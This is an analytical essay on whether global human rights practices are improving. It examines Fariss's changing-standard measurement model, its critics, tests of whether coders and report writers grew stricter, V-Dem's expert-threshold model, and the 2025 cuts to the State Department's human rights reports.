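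Neither check can show which group of items stayed constant. Both are good evidence that the reports and the event records diverged, but this could also have happened if conduct stayed the same and the people who record mass killings became gradually less willing to call something a mass killing. Fariss considered this unlikely because compilers keep updating their records and look for extreme events. That argument depends on how people produce the data, and critics dispute whether events as rare as mass killings can serve as the anchor.

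### Do governments keep the treaties they sign?

The choice of model also matters for research on treaties. Several earlier studies found that countries that ratified the UN Convention Against Torture later had worse human rights scores than countries that had not. Some scholars concluded that the treaty was mostly cover for abusers, and others proposed theories of why a government that tortures would want to sign.

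A standard that becomes stricter can by itself make countries' conduct appear to get worse after they ratify a human rights treaty. The years after ratification come later, on average, than the years before it, so monitors judge them more strictly. Suppose a country's conduct improves by 0.3 units after it ratifies, while monitors become 0.5 units stricter. An analyst who assumes a constant standard will conclude that its conduct got worse by 0.2 units. Comparing ratifiers with non-ratifiers in the same year would avoid most of this problem, since monitors would be equally strict with both groups.

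Fariss ran the same regression on the scores from each model. It related a country's score to whether the country had ratified the convention, controlling for democracy, income per person, population and the previous year's score. The coefficient on ratification was negative with the constant-standard scores, as in earlier work, but positive with the changing-standard scores.

There is strong evidence that the two coefficients differ (p < 0.004) but weaker evidence that the second is above zero (p < 0.098). Fariss calls both results statistically significant, though the second doesn't meet the usual cutoff of 0.05. So the regression gives good reason to doubt the old negative finding but only modest support for a positive one. It also can't show that the treaty changed governments' behaviour, because those that already respect human rights may be more likely to ratify it.

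Later work strengthened the evidence for the positive association. In *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, Fariss (2017) found that countries that ratify human rights treaties respect rights more, and that this holds across a variety of measures and model specifications.

The model doesn't correct one possible bias. In a 2003 criticism of Hathaway's study, the legal scholars Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks pointed out that ratifying a treaty may itself attract scrutiny. If monitors look harder at a country because it has ratified, they hold it to a higher standard than other countries. The model has only one set of thresholds per item per year, so it would treat the extra reports of abuse as worse conduct. In that case the true association would be more positive than Fariss's estimate.

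### Later versions of the scores

For the 2019 reply, Fariss extended the data to cover 1946 to 2015 and added three items, for a total of 16. The additions were a new record of mass killing by states since the Second World War, a record of "negative sanctions" from 1948 to 1982, and a PTS score from Human Rights Watch reports for 2013 to 2015. Fariss concluded that practices were still improving, as the reply's title states.

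From 2019, Fariss also fixed the thresholds of CIRI's political imprisonment score and the ITT data. The 2014 model allowed these thresholds to change over time, but its estimates showed no trend. Fixing them gives the model two more anchors, which cover lesser abuses than mass killing, but they can no longer be used to check whether the changes estimated in other thresholds are an artefact.

The latest release comes from Fariss, Kenwick and Reuning (2020), in *Estimating one-sided-killings from a robust measurement model of human rights*. They extended the model to use counts of people killed by governments, while allowing for governments hiding killings and destroying evidence. For each country and year, the model estimates a score for respect for rights, the probability that the government killed non-combatants, and a range of likely death counts. Fariss and colleagues present it as a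 more precise measure of repression, but their summary gives no new figure for the global trend.

The scores from this release run from 1946 to 2019, and Our World in Data still offered them on its *Physical Integrity Rights Score* page in July 2026. According to the notes on its chart, a large positive score means abuses are rare relative to other countries and years. A score of zero therefore doesn't mark any particular level of abuse.

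The Political Terror Scale (PTS), one of the main inputs, now runs through 2024, five years beyond the latent scores. Researchers could not extend the trend by adding the new PTS scores alone, because the thresholds for those scores can change and the new years would have no fixed reference point. They would also need event records for the same years, and would probably have to revise the results as more evidence of recent killings came out.

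## The dispute over mass killings as the anchor

In 2018 David Cingranelli, one of CIRI's founders, and Mikhail Filippov replaced every score for torture, political imprisonment and other lesser abuses in the data behind Fariss's model with random numbers. The model produced the same improving trend. When they changed the model so that all the items could affect the estimates in a similar way, the improvement disappeared. They concluded that the trend came from rare events such as genocide, while far more common abuses barely counted.

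Fariss's 2019 reply is convincing about the changed model, but it does not refute the result with random numbers. Accepting the improving trend therefore requires an assumption about how mass killing relates to torture and imprisonment.

### Random numbers in place of real scores

In *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov describe three ways to draw the random numbers. The simplest gave every possible score the same chance, so a country's CIRI torture score was 0, 1 or 2 with a probability of one third each. The second drew each score as often as it occurs in the real data as a whole, and the third as often as it occurs in that country's own record. The third is the fairest test because it removes the order of a country's good and bad years but keeps most other information, so a country that usually scores badly still does. All three methods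 produced similar improving trends.

This looks damning, but it follows from how the model works. When an item's thresholds can move every year, they absorb whatever happens to its world average. Suppose the killing records imply that conduct improved by one unit. The model then fits the torture scores by moving the torture thresholds:

| Change in conduct implied by torture scores under a constant standard | Change in conduct implied by killing records | Estimated change in the torture standard |
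|---|---|---|
| 0.5 worse | 1 better | 1.5 stricter |
| None | 1 better | 1 stricter |
| 0.5 better | 1 better | 0.5 stricter |
| 2 better | 1 better | 1 laxer |

The estimated improvement is about one unit in every row, however the torture scores change, and would be about the same even if they were random.

Fariss replied that random scores only add noise around the trend that the event-based items set. That is correct, but it is also more or less what the critics were saying. The real report-based scores help rank countries within a year and show how one country moves relative to the others, but they have almost no effect on whether the world average goes up or down.

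Part of the disagreement is about what it means to weight mass killings heavily. Fariss is right that the model doesn't assign them high discrimination, but an item with ordinary discrimination can still determine the trend if the thresholds of all the other items are allowed to change over time.

Cingranelli and Filippov also extended the data to 2050 by repeating one decade's killings, with random numbers for the lesser abuses. The average didn't improve when they repeated the killings of 1981–1990, but it improved steadily with those of 1991–2000 and strongly with those of 2001–2010.

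Killings in these projections don't become steadily rarer from decade to decade, yet the average keeps rising in two of the three. This is probably because most countries have no mass killings, and each further year without one is slight evidence of good conduct. With a threshold at −3 and a discrimination of 1, a year without a mass killing is only 3% more likely at θ = 1 than at θ = 0, but thirty such years in a row are about 2.5 times as likely. Fariss reasonably distinguishes this kind of extrapolation from estimating scores from observed records. Still, the same slow drift could explain some of the rise before 2010, alongside the fall in recorded killings.

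### When every standard can move

The model that showed no improvement had no anchor, so it couldn't compare one year with another. This is Fariss's main objection.

Fariss also found that this model places the worst cases in recent years. It's easy to see how that could happen if a model in effect measures each country against the average for its own year:

| | Country's conduct | World average that year | Distance from the average |
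|---|---|---|---|
| Government A, 1975 | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| Government B, 2005 | −3 | 1 | −4 |

B behaves better than A but scores worse because the rest of the world has improved. The model also ranks cases from recent years as the worst, which is hard to believe for a period that includes the Khmer Rouge's rule in Cambodia in the late 1970s. Together, these two objections rule out the model as evidence that nothing improved.

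The critics had a better way to treat all the items alike, which was to hold them all fixed instead of letting them all move. This constant-standard model can compare years, and Fariss's own version of it gave a roughly flat average. It fits the data less well than the changing-standard model, but a sceptic could answer that the worse fit comes from forcing two different kinds of conduct onto one scale.

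### The annual reports without the killing records

Fariss therefore also estimated constant-standard models without the mass-killing data, using only the report-based items. Most of these models also showed improvement. The average flattened only when Fariss added the torture and Political Terror Scale items that come from State Department reports.

The raw scores have a similar pattern. In Fariss's plots, CIRI's scores for political imprisonment and disappearance improve, and its score for extrajudicial killing is flat from 1981 to 2011. CIRI's torture score is the only report-based item that declines.

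This is better evidence than the reply's simulations, because it doesn't depend on mass killings or on a correction for stricter monitors. If monitors became stricter about disappearances, the true improvement was larger than the raw scores show. Anyone who doubts the improvement would have to argue that monitors became more lenient about disappearances, or that governments became better at hiding them. The second is possible, but no one in this debate has shown that it happened enough to account for the improvement.

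The flat score for extrajudicial killing is harder to explain, because the event-based records also cover killings by governments and show a decline. CIRI's scale may hide some of the improvement, because its worst score covers both hundreds of killings and thousands. Monitors may also have become better at finding small numbers of killings. Or governments may have stopped massacring people while their police killed no fewer suspects, in which case the mass-killing records are a poor guide even to other kinds of killing.

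The scores can't show whether the standard for torture tightened more than the others, as Fariss thinks, or torture really didn't decline. The average is flat only when certain torture and terror-scale items are included, but this only identifies where the disagreement is and doesn't justify leaving those items out.

### Do killing and lesser abuses move together?

Cingranelli and Filippov argue that mass killing is a different kind of conduct from torture and imprisonment. They note that it happens only in authoritarian and failed states, whereas police in almost any country may beat a prisoner. It also often accompanies civil war. If civil wars became less common, mass killings would probably become rarer without any change in how police treat prisoners.

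They also question whether people recorded mass killings in the same way throughout. Inconsistent recording could explain away the trend only if compilers miss a larger share of killings now than they did during the Cold War, which seems unlikely except in the last few years of any dataset.

The objection about different kinds of conduct is more serious, because a single trait can describe all the items only if they rise and fall together. Fariss shows that the latent scores vary with the category a country received on each of the 16 items in the 2019 version. This is only weak evidence for a single trait, because the model estimates the latent scores from those same items.

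Most tests of whether items share one trait have a further weakness here. They look at whether countries that do badly on one item also do badly on another, and such a pattern can hold in every year even if the two abuses have different trends. Here is an invented example with two countries:

| | Mass killings per decade | Torture cases per year |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, 1980s | 4 | 500 |
| Country B, 1980s | 2 | 100 |
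| Country A, 2000s | 2 | 500 |
| Country B, 2000s | 0 | 100 |

In both decades, A is worse than B on killing and torture, so the two seem to go together. But killing has fallen in both countries, while torture hasn't changed. An analyst who used killing as the anchor would estimate an improvement and conclude that the standard for torture had become stricter.

Cingranelli's later work provides some evidence for a link. Binghamton University's *The path to harm* (2026) describes research in which Cingranelli and Skip Mark found that abuses tend to escalate in a certain order. Violations of the right to a fair trial come early, followed by torture, then restrictions on unions, judges, speech and association, then political imprisonment and the loss of free elections, and finally widespread extrajudicial killing. An indicator based on this sequence would have given at least two years' warning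 of six of the seven genocides after 1990.

A fixed order is roughly what a single trait with a different threshold for each abuse would produce. As a government's respect for rights falls, it crosses the threshold for torture first and for mass killing last. The order also fits Mark and colleagues' finding that protection from torture is among the least respected rights, while protection from killing, disappearance and political imprisonment is among the most respected. So Cingranelli's own research gives some support to the view that these abuses belong on one scale.

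But the order in which governments escalate abuses doesn't show that they reduce them in reverse order. A government might stop mass killing because it has won a civil war, but keep the torturers it employed during the war. Even a government that does reverse the order can improve enough to stop mass killing while still being far from stopping torture. The model would then correctly show that conduct had improved, although a prisoner might not notice any difference.

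Binghamton University also reports that Mark and Cingranelli counted 47 state-led atrocities in 2022, the most in any year they have recorded. Taken at face value, this is evidence against a recent decline in killing. However, they identify atrocities from State Department reports, and a stricter standard in those reports could raise the count without any increase in killing. Cingranelli considers the reporting consistent up to the most recent edition, so the earlier disagreement applies to this count too.

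### Would two traits solve the problem?

One response is to estimate two traits, one for mass killing and one for lesser abuses. This would be more realistic if the two do move separately, but the killing records would then anchor only the first trait. If the thresholds for all the lesser abuses could still move, nothing would determine the average of the second trait over time. An analyst could then find a clear decline in mass killing but be unable to tell whether torture had become more or less common.

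The second trait would need its own anchor. A record of "negative sanctions", which Fariss added in 2019, covers forms of repression much more common than mass killing, but it ends in 1982, soon after the estimated improvement begins. Political imprisonment is more promising because its scores run from 1981 to 2011, and Fariss now holds its thresholds fixed.

That choice depends partly on the killing records, because Fariss made it after seeing the results of a model anchored on them. However, Amnesty's original focus on political prisoners is a separate reason to expect a steady standard. With imprisonment as the anchor, the second trait would probably improve as well. This tells us something about torture only if governments that jail fewer opponents also torture fewer people, including ordinary criminal suspects.

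Mass killings also provide little information about change in countries where they are very unlikely. Suppose a country is at θ = 3 and the threshold for mass killing is at −3. With a discrimination of 1, its chance of a mass killing in a given year is about 0.25%. If it improves to θ = 4, the chance falls to 0.09%, and no realistic amount of data from that country could reveal the difference. The model therefore has to rely mostly on countries where mass killings occur to estimate how much stricter monitors became, and then apply that estimate to every country. If monitors became stricter with dictatorships but not with democracies, or the reverse, the estimated trends for peaceful countries could be wrong.

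Cingranelli and Filippov found many of the country estimates hard to believe. They plotted the United States beside Mongolia (then a Soviet satellite), Venezuela, Afghanistan, South Africa and Mexico, and called the trends "non-intuitive". Fariss discusses Sweden today and the United States in 1953 as unexpected cases, and distinguishes face validity (whether results look right) from concurrent validity (whether they agree with other measures). Surprising results are worth checking, but intuition is a weak test here because people's impressions of these countries may come partly from the same reports.

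### Sweden's torture record

Torture scores can depend on more than how much torture occurs, as in Sweden. Eck and Fariss (2018), in *Ill Treatment and Torture in Sweden*, point out that Amnesty and the State Department have repeatedly reported allegations of torture and ill-treatment by Swedish security forces. Few people think of Sweden as a country that tortures. Eck and Fariss explain the allegations partly by the openness of its institutions, which makes abuse easier to document.

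Suppose police in an open country abuse 10 prisoners in a year and monitors learn of nine, while police in a closed country abuse 100 and monitors learn of five. CIRI would give both countries a 1 for occasional torture, although the closed country has ten times as many victims. If the open country had been closed twenty years earlier, its record might have worsened since then simply because victims could now complain.

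This is a plausible reason for torture scores to stay flat or decline while other abuses become less common. Mass graves are hard to hide forever, but torture in a cell may leave no evidence unless a lawyer, doctor or journalist can get inside. As more countries became democracies, monitors could probably document a larger share of the torture there. Evidence from one country can't show how large this effect was worldwide, and a model with the same thresholds for every country can't correct for it.

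### Does a longer report mean a worse score?

David Richards, CIRI's other founder, took the opposite side in a 2016 article that called information effects a myth. According to Greene, Park and Colaresi in *Machine Learning Human Rights and Wrongs*, he argues that coders respond to particular words. If a report describes torture as "widespread" or "systematic", the country gets a bad score whether the report has 300 words or 3,000. More detail alone should therefore not lower the score.

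Greene and colleagues tested whether coders had scored the wording of reports consistently over time. They trained various computer programs on ten-year stretches of State Department reports to predict Political Terror Scale scores for 2006 to 2010. If the coders had been consistent, a program trained on old reports should have done about as well as one trained on newer ones. Instead, accuracy fell as the training reports got older. Older scores weren't harder to predict in themselves, because programs tested on reports from their own period were about 75% accurate in every period.

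Some of the change was in subject matter, as words about rape, landmines and displaced people became more useful for predicting a bad score. The usefulness of words for how common an abuse was changed less, and "common" stayed important throughout, which partly supports Richards.

The programs' errors also didn't match what a simple shift to stricter scoring would produce. If coders had come to score the same words more harshly, programs trained on older reports should have predicted milder scores for later reports than the coders gave. Greene and colleagues found no consistent pattern of this kind, and several programs predicted harsher scores than the coders gave.

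This is evidence against the idea that coders became harsher, but Fariss's claim is mainly about the people who write the reports, so Richards and Fariss could both be right. If a State Department official in 1985 called torture "widespread" after hearing of 200 cases, and a successor in 2005 used the same word after hearing of 60, the officials' standard would have tightened even if coders treated the word identically in both years.

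Park, Greene and Colaresi (2020), in *Human Rights are (Increasingly) Plural*, looked at the tone of the reports. They expected State Department reports to become more negative between 1977 and 2016 if monitors' expectations and access to evidence had grown faster than governments improved. They found a very slight decline in tone with one method, mostly before 1985, and no decline with a more accurate method.

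A flat average tone has the same two explanations as a flat average score. Park and colleagues found that the reports came to judge more specific rights and distinguish more finely between them. They suggest that governments may find the newer rights harder to protect, so an unchanged overall tone could hide improvement on the older ones. This makes a stricter standard more plausible, but it doesn't show how much stricter monitors became about torture.

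### Repression that leaves no record

Even a perfect record of killings and torture could mislead if governments change their methods. Titova and colleagues found that in the data of Brazil's truth commission, revealed repression under the military regime tended to be lower when concealed repression was higher. If a government replaces public killings with torture that leaves no marks, recorded killings fall while torture increases, and mass killing fails as an anchor.

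A government that has crushed its opponents may also no longer need to kill or imprison anyone, because people are too afraid to organize. Suppose it kills 10,000 people in one year and then rules for twenty years without serious opposition. The event records would show no mass killings after the first year, and Fariss's model would estimate that the government's conduct had improved.

That estimate is right if the latent trait is the abuse people actually suffer, which has declined, but it may be wrong if the trait is the government's willingness to abuse people who challenge it, which may not have changed. Titova and colleagues include deterrence in their measure, which they estimate by combining observed repression with surveys of what the public thinks of activists. They have done this only for Russia since 2020, so their results can't be used to estimate how much of the global decline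 in mass killing came from fear.

Fariss's scores also agree with those of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that surveys thousands of experts on individual countries. This is useful because the experts don't have to rely on the annual reports or on lists of mass killings. But the two sources can agree closely across countries mostly because both rate Denmark well and Myanmar badly, so agreement between their trends matters more here. The experts may also miss what governments hide. For Russia, the trend in V-Dem's scores resembles Titova and colleagues' estimates of revealed repression, not their estimates of total repression.

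## Scoring the same documents again

Fariss attributes the flat averages to stricter reports, but the academics who code those reports could also have become stricter. The coders' standards are easier to check because other people can rescore the old reports. Arnon and colleagues used computer programs, and then people, to look for changes in scoring.

### Programs trained on different decades

Arnon and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a country's score from the words of its report. They trained each classifier on ten years of reports and scores, starting with 1977–1986, then 1978–1987, and so on up to 2002–2011. They then used all the classifiers to score reports from 2012 to 2016. If the link between words and scores had stayed the same, classifiers trained on the oldest reports should have done about as well as those trained on the newest.

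Across 29 classifiers, from simple word-counting methods to neural networks, accuracy rose by 20 to 30% as the training years approached the test years. Depending on the scale, classifiers trained on the newest data got about 190 to 280 more scores right than those trained on the oldest.

A change in vocabulary could explain this even if every writer and coder has kept the same standard. Recent reports describe "stress and duress" methods, for example, which early reports would probably have left out. A classifier trained on early reports has no examples linking such words to good or bad scores, so it will make more mistakes. But if unfamiliar words were the only problem, you would expect the mistakes to be too harsh about as often as too mild.

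Instead, classifiers trained on early reports gave recent reports milder scores, on average, than the coders did, and this gap shrank as the training years moved forward. When the researchers ran the test backwards, classifiers trained on recent reports scored reports from 1977 to 1981 more harshly than the coders had, as Arnon, Haschke and Park report in the *Appendix*.

This is better evidence than the drop in accuracy that the standard became stricter, but it isn't conclusive. When a document contains unfamiliar words, a classifier tends to predict the scores that were common in its training years. If those scores were a little milder on average, its predictions will be too mild. The yearly averages were close to flat, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

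Greene, Park and Colaresi had found no consistent direction in the errors when they ran a similar test. But they used whole State Department reports, while Political Terror Scale (PTS) coders use only the section on torture, killing and other abuses of the person. Arnon and colleagues used only that section, which is a good reason to give their result more weight.

The predictions were probably mild because coders had become harsher about the same words, or because the reports had started to describe kinds of abuse that the old classifiers had never learned to count. But the test can't detect whether officials started using words such as "widespread" for fewer cases, which is the change that matters most to Fariss's argument. The classifier and the coder would both give the word a bad score, so they would agree even though the official had become stricter.

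### Old reports with the dates removed

To test the coders themselves, Arnon and colleagues added old reports to the PTS team's routine work in autumn 2016. Each coder received 50 to 60 reports on 2015 and about as many on 2005, with dates and other obvious signs of the year blacked out. The researchers assigned the reports at random but never gave any coder the same country twice. After the coders settled their disagreements in the usual way, the researchers compared the new scores for 2005 with those coders gave in 2006.

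The comparison covered 177 reports, and the two scores matched for 118 of them. The 2016 coders gave a higher (worse) score to 21 reports and a lower one to 38. The average score fell from 2.56 to 2.45.

Arnon and colleagues found no significant difference, but they used a test meant for two unrelated sets of reports. Such a test treats the large differences between countries as noise, although the same countries appear in both sets. It is better to compare each report with itself:

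| Method | Average change | Standard error | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated samples, as in the study | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Each report compared with itself | −0.11 | 0.045 | 0.02 |
| Sign test on 21 against 38 | – | – | 0.04 |

The sign test leaves out the reports whose score stayed the same and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 21 to 38. Arnon and colleagues used a closely related method, McNemar's test, to compare their classifiers. Anyone who gives saved AI answers to a new judge should likewise pair each answer's old and new scores.

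So the coders probably became a little more lenient. (The appendix calls the change "more stringent", which contradicts its own definition of a negative difference.) Greater leniency can't explain stricter scores, and may even have hidden some of the increase in the reports' strictness.

The paired comparison supports the study's main conclusion better than the original test does. The researchers had planned for a difference of 0.3, so their test could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 in either direction. The paired comparison gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.20 to −0.02, so it is unlikely that coders became stricter.

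This evidence covers only one decade. Arnon and colleagues considered using reports from the 1980s or 1990s, but worried that coders would recognize them from their style and references to the Cold War. Coders could therefore have become stricter before 2006 without the experiment showing it. The experiment also tested only PTS coders, so it provides no evidence about CIRI's.

The blinding was imperfect too, because a coder who reads about a calm and stable Syria knows the report is old. The coders also knew they were in an experiment, though not what it was for. Most said they couldn't tell the two years apart, and leaving out the countries with the worst scores made little difference. The coders in 2006 had read the reports with nothing blacked out, which might explain some of the small shift towards leniency.

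The researchers also trained classifiers on the 2015 reports and used them to score reports from earlier years. Accuracy fell gradually going back to 2005. The coders' standards had barely changed over that decade, so the drop probably came from changes in the content or wording of the reports.

### Which standards moved?

Arnon and colleagues repeated the classifier test for each of the four CIRI scores, using only the matching part of the State Department report. Their results differ from Fariss's for three of the four:

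| CIRI score | Fariss's thresholds | Classifier accuracy in Arnon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | Stricter | Rose by about 25–40% |
| Political imprisonment | No trend | Rose by about 25–40% |
| Extrajudicial killing | Stricter | Little or no change |
| Disappearance | Stricter | Little or no change |

Arnon and colleagues conclude that standards changed for imprisonment, contrary to Fariss, and hardly changed for killings and disappearances. But the two methods measure different things. The classifiers relate the scores only to the text of the reports. Fariss's thresholds relate the scores to conduct, with mass-killing records as the anchor, so they can reflect changes in either the reports or the coding.

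Both sets of results could therefore be right. If officials began to use strong words to describe smaller numbers of killings, Fariss's thresholds would become stricter while the classifiers stayed just as accurate. If the reports began to discuss imprisonment under new headings and in new terms, old classifiers would become less accurate without anyone becoming stricter. The reports did change in this way, with the sections on torture and arrest gaining many subheadings while those on killing and disappearance gained few or none.

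For the separate CIRI scores, Arnon and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy, which is the weaker kind of evidence. The article gives 2012 to 2016 as the test years, but CIRI's scores end in 2011, so the CIRI tests presumably used earlier reports.

The disagreement about imprisonment matters because Fariss has kept the thresholds for that item fixed since 2019. If monitors did become stricter about political imprisonment, some of that strictness would show up in the model's estimates as worse conduct, and the true improvement would be larger than estimated.

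### More rights in every report

Arnon and colleagues doubt that changes in style explain their results, because official reports rarely change their structure. This is hard to reconcile with the study by Park and colleagues, which shares an author with theirs. The State Department's 1977 reports had 11 headings and subheadings in all. By 2015, "Denial of Fair Public Trial", once a single heading, had subheadings for trial procedures, political prisoners and other matters.

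A new heading can cover a topic that earlier reports already discussed. The reports had no section on government corruption until 2005, but earlier ones often discussed it under arrests or unfair trials. Park and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on paragraphs from 2015 and 2016, using the headings above them as labels, and used it to sort the paragraphs of older reports. They counted a right as covered in a year if that year's reports had, on average, at least one paragraph about it per country.

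By that rule, the reports covered 2 rights in 1977 and 62 in 2014. Coverage of prison conditions grew from 0.14 paragraphs per country to about five, and coverage of rape and domestic violence grew from almost none to about five. Amnesty's reports and Human Rights Watch's press releases also covered more rights over time.

The 1977 figure of 2 is probably too low. The reports were so short that few subjects could average a full paragraph, and a classifier trained on modern wording may miss older descriptions of the same abuse. Still, the increase is so large that better classification probably wouldn't remove it.

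Much of the new material shouldn't affect the PTS, because its coders don't use the sections on discrimination or workers' rights. But they do use the section that covers prison conditions. Under the same rules, a coder today who reads five paragraphs about overcrowded cells might mark a country down for them, which a coder in 1980 who read nothing about them had no reason to do. Scores can therefore become stricter even if nobody changes their mind about how bad a given abuse is.

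Park and colleagues suggest building future measures on rights that the reports have covered throughout, such as protection from arbitrary arrest. This would keep newly added subjects from affecting the trend. But it wouldn't keep the writers' standards constant, since an official can write one paragraph about arrests every year and still judge them more harshly over time.

### Experts with different yardsticks

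V-Dem, which surveys country experts, can't repeat the PTS experiment as easily. Its experts rate countries from their own knowledge, so there is no fixed document for someone else to score. V-Dem instead tries to estimate how strict each expert is.

Usually about five experts rate a country for each year. One question covers political killings, on a scale from 0 (systematic) to 4 (none). A 2 means they happen "occasionally", and a 3 means "a few isolated cases". Two experts who know the same facts could easily disagree about which score fits.

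Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, handle this with an item response model in which each expert has their own thresholds. The probability that expert r gives country c a score of k in year t is

P(y = k) = F(γ(r,k) − β(r)z(c,t)) − F(γ(r,k−1) − β(r)z(c,t))

Here z is the latent trait, such as freedom from political killings. The γ values set the expert's thresholds, and β measures how reliably the expert's ratings follow the trait. F is the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic curve. The formula has the same form as Fariss's, except that the thresholds vary by expert instead of by year.

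Suppose a country is at z = 0.5 and two experts each have β = 1. The lenient expert's threshold between a 2 and a 3 is 0, and the strict expert's is 1. The lenient expert then has a 69% chance of giving at least a 3, and the strict one has a 31% chance. An average of the raw scores would depend on which experts V-Dem recruited, but a model that accounts for their thresholds can correct for the difference.

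But the model has to estimate those thresholds, and most experts rate only one country, so V-Dem faces the identification problem again, this time between countries. If Norway's experts rated only Norway and Chad's rated only Chad, nobody could tell whether one country scored higher because its government was better or because its experts were more generous.

V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period, and others to rate several countries for a single year, usually 2012. Few people know enough about other countries to do this well. Since 2016 V-Dem has also used vignettes, which are short descriptions, without names or dates, of invented countries.

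A vignette might say, to invent an example, that police killed three opposition organizers in one province during the year, and that the government condemned the killings but prosecuted nobody. A vignette contains everything an expert needs to answer the question (V-Dem 2018), so if one expert gives this one a 2 and another a 3, they must be reading the scale differently. V-Dem tries to write each vignette to fall near the border between two scores, where even a small difference in strictness can change the answer.

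There still aren't enough shared ratings to compare all the experts. The model therefore starts from the average of the raw scores, in effect assuming that experts are equally strict, and adjusts where the shared ratings show otherwise. Pemstein and colleagues chose this starting point because a more neutral one sometimes pulled northern European countries towards the middle of the scale, even though their experts gave them perfect scores. But differences between experts can go uncorrected where shared ratings are scarce.

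V-Dem has found that experts' standards can depend on the period they study. Its historical experts mainly rate the years before 1900, but they also rated 1900 to 1920, so V-Dem could compare them with the experts on the modern period. Many of the historical experts were more lenient, probably because they were used to less democratic governments. V-Dem corrects for the average gap when it sets the model's starting values. It also asks newer recruits to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000, so that they judge recent years against a longer history.

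However, γ(r,k) has no t, so V-Dem's model lets standards differ between experts but assumes that each expert's standard stays the same over time. Fariss's model instead lets the standard change from year to year but applies the same one to every country. If all of V-Dem's experts on a country became stricter at once, the country would appear to become less democratic. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, defend V-Dem's methods but accept that the model probably couldn't correct for this.

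### Have the experts become more pessimistic?

Little and Meng suspect in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that something like this has happened. The average democracy scores from V-Dem and Freedom House, which both rely on expert judgement, declined modestly in the decade to 2021. Little and Meng looked for the same decline in indicators that need little judgement, and mostly didn't find it.

Ruling parties have lost elections at roughly the same rate since about 2000. An index of whether voters have a real choice of parties rose from around 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s and then stayed there. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their legal term 234 times. They tried to stay on in 60 of those cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but murders of journalists have fallen since about 2008.

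Little and Meng explain how a shared bias could produce the gap between these indicators and the expert scores:

change in average score = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

The bias could grow if, for example, the news carries more stories about threats to democracy and experts don't fully allow for the extra coverage. Little and Meng recognize that leaders may instead have turned to subtler methods that their indicators miss, but they think bias explains at least part of the gap.

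Knutsen and colleagues favour the explanation that Little and Meng's indicators miss too much. Many elected leaders now weaken courts, the press and civil society without cancelling elections. Among countries that score at least 0.4 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, the correlation between that index and Little and Meng's is only 0.16. The two measure different things, so a flat line in one isn't strong evidence against a decline in the other.

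They also argue that general pessimism should have little effect on V-Dem's scores because experts answer specific questions with defined answers, and most know their country well. The model also gives less weight to experts who disagree with their colleagues, but this safeguard works only if the pessimists are a minority. If most of a country's experts became more pessimistic together, the model could give less weight to those who hadn't.

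*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, and 88% said that global democracy had declined over the past decade. To see whether this view affects how experts judge their own country, the researchers put the global question first for about half of them. The others began with questions about democracy and restaurant quality in their own country.

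| Trend in the expert's own country (0 = large decline, 1 = large improvement) | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global democracy made the experts more negative about restaurants but had no clear effect on their view of democracy at home. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their general mood from affecting their judgments about their own subject. They may be right, but the interval for democracy includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants. A single survey question is also a weak substitute for years of bad news, especially for people who already believed that democracy was declining.

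The researchers then compared the experts' answers with how those experts had coded their countries between 2012 and 2023. For indicators of liberal democracy, moving from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic view of the world was associated with a difference of 0.09 in the coded change, where 1 is the largest change possible. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most.

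The effect and the decline it might explain are both small compared with the whole scale. The experts in this sample coded an average change of −0.03. Their average answer about global trends was 0.18, where 0.5 means no change. If pessimism caused the whole association, neutral experts would have coded changes about 0.09 × (0.5 − 0.18) ≈ 0.03 higher, enough to cancel the average decline.

Pessimism probably doesn't cause the whole association. An expert who has watched democracy decline at home may conclude that it is declining elsewhere too. The experts' coding was also more closely related to their view of their own country, with a difference of 0.16. So the survey doesn't show that pessimism created the decline, but it doesn't rule out a substantial contribution.

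V-Dem could test whether experts' standards change by giving the same experts the same vignettes several years apart. If they rated a vignette more harshly the second time, their standards would have changed. But vignettes supply all the facts, so they can't show whether bad news has made experts believe that more abuses are happening in the countries they rate.

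## The 2025 cuts to the State Department's human rights reports

Coders and experts change their standards slowly, if at all, but the State Department changed its reports in a single edition, the one covering 2024, which it released on 12 August 2025. According to Hansler and Atwood's *State Department human rights report scaled back*, staff had largely finished that edition before Donald Trump's second term began in January 2025, and the department then revised it heavily.

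NPR's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights* describes an internal memo that told editors to remove about two-thirds of the text, including every category of abuse that no statute explicitly requires the reports to cover. They were to keep one "illustrative incident" in each remaining category, however common the abuse. A political appointee was to review the reports on 20 countries, among them Canada, Germany, Israel, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. By NPR's count, the published reports were about a third as long as the previous year's. Those on El Salvador and Moldova were more than 75% shorter. Axios also describes the reports on Israel, the West Bank and Gaza as far shorter. The limit of one example was new, but the department had long used selected examples, which an appendix to the previous edition describes as "illustrative" (State Department, 2024).

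The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) lists fair trials, privacy, freedom of assembly, freedom of movement and elections among the subjects that lost their own sections. Freedom House's *Assessing the Damage* adds prison conditions, and Human Rights Watch's *US* (2025) adds government corruption and abuses against women, LGBT people and people with disabilities.

A department spokesperson told Axios that the changes removed redundancy, made the reports more readable and kept out "political biases and cherry-picking". An official told ABC News (2025) that the earlier draft reflected priorities that voters had rejected. Human Rights Watch accused the department of whitewashing abuses by governments the administration wanted good relations with.

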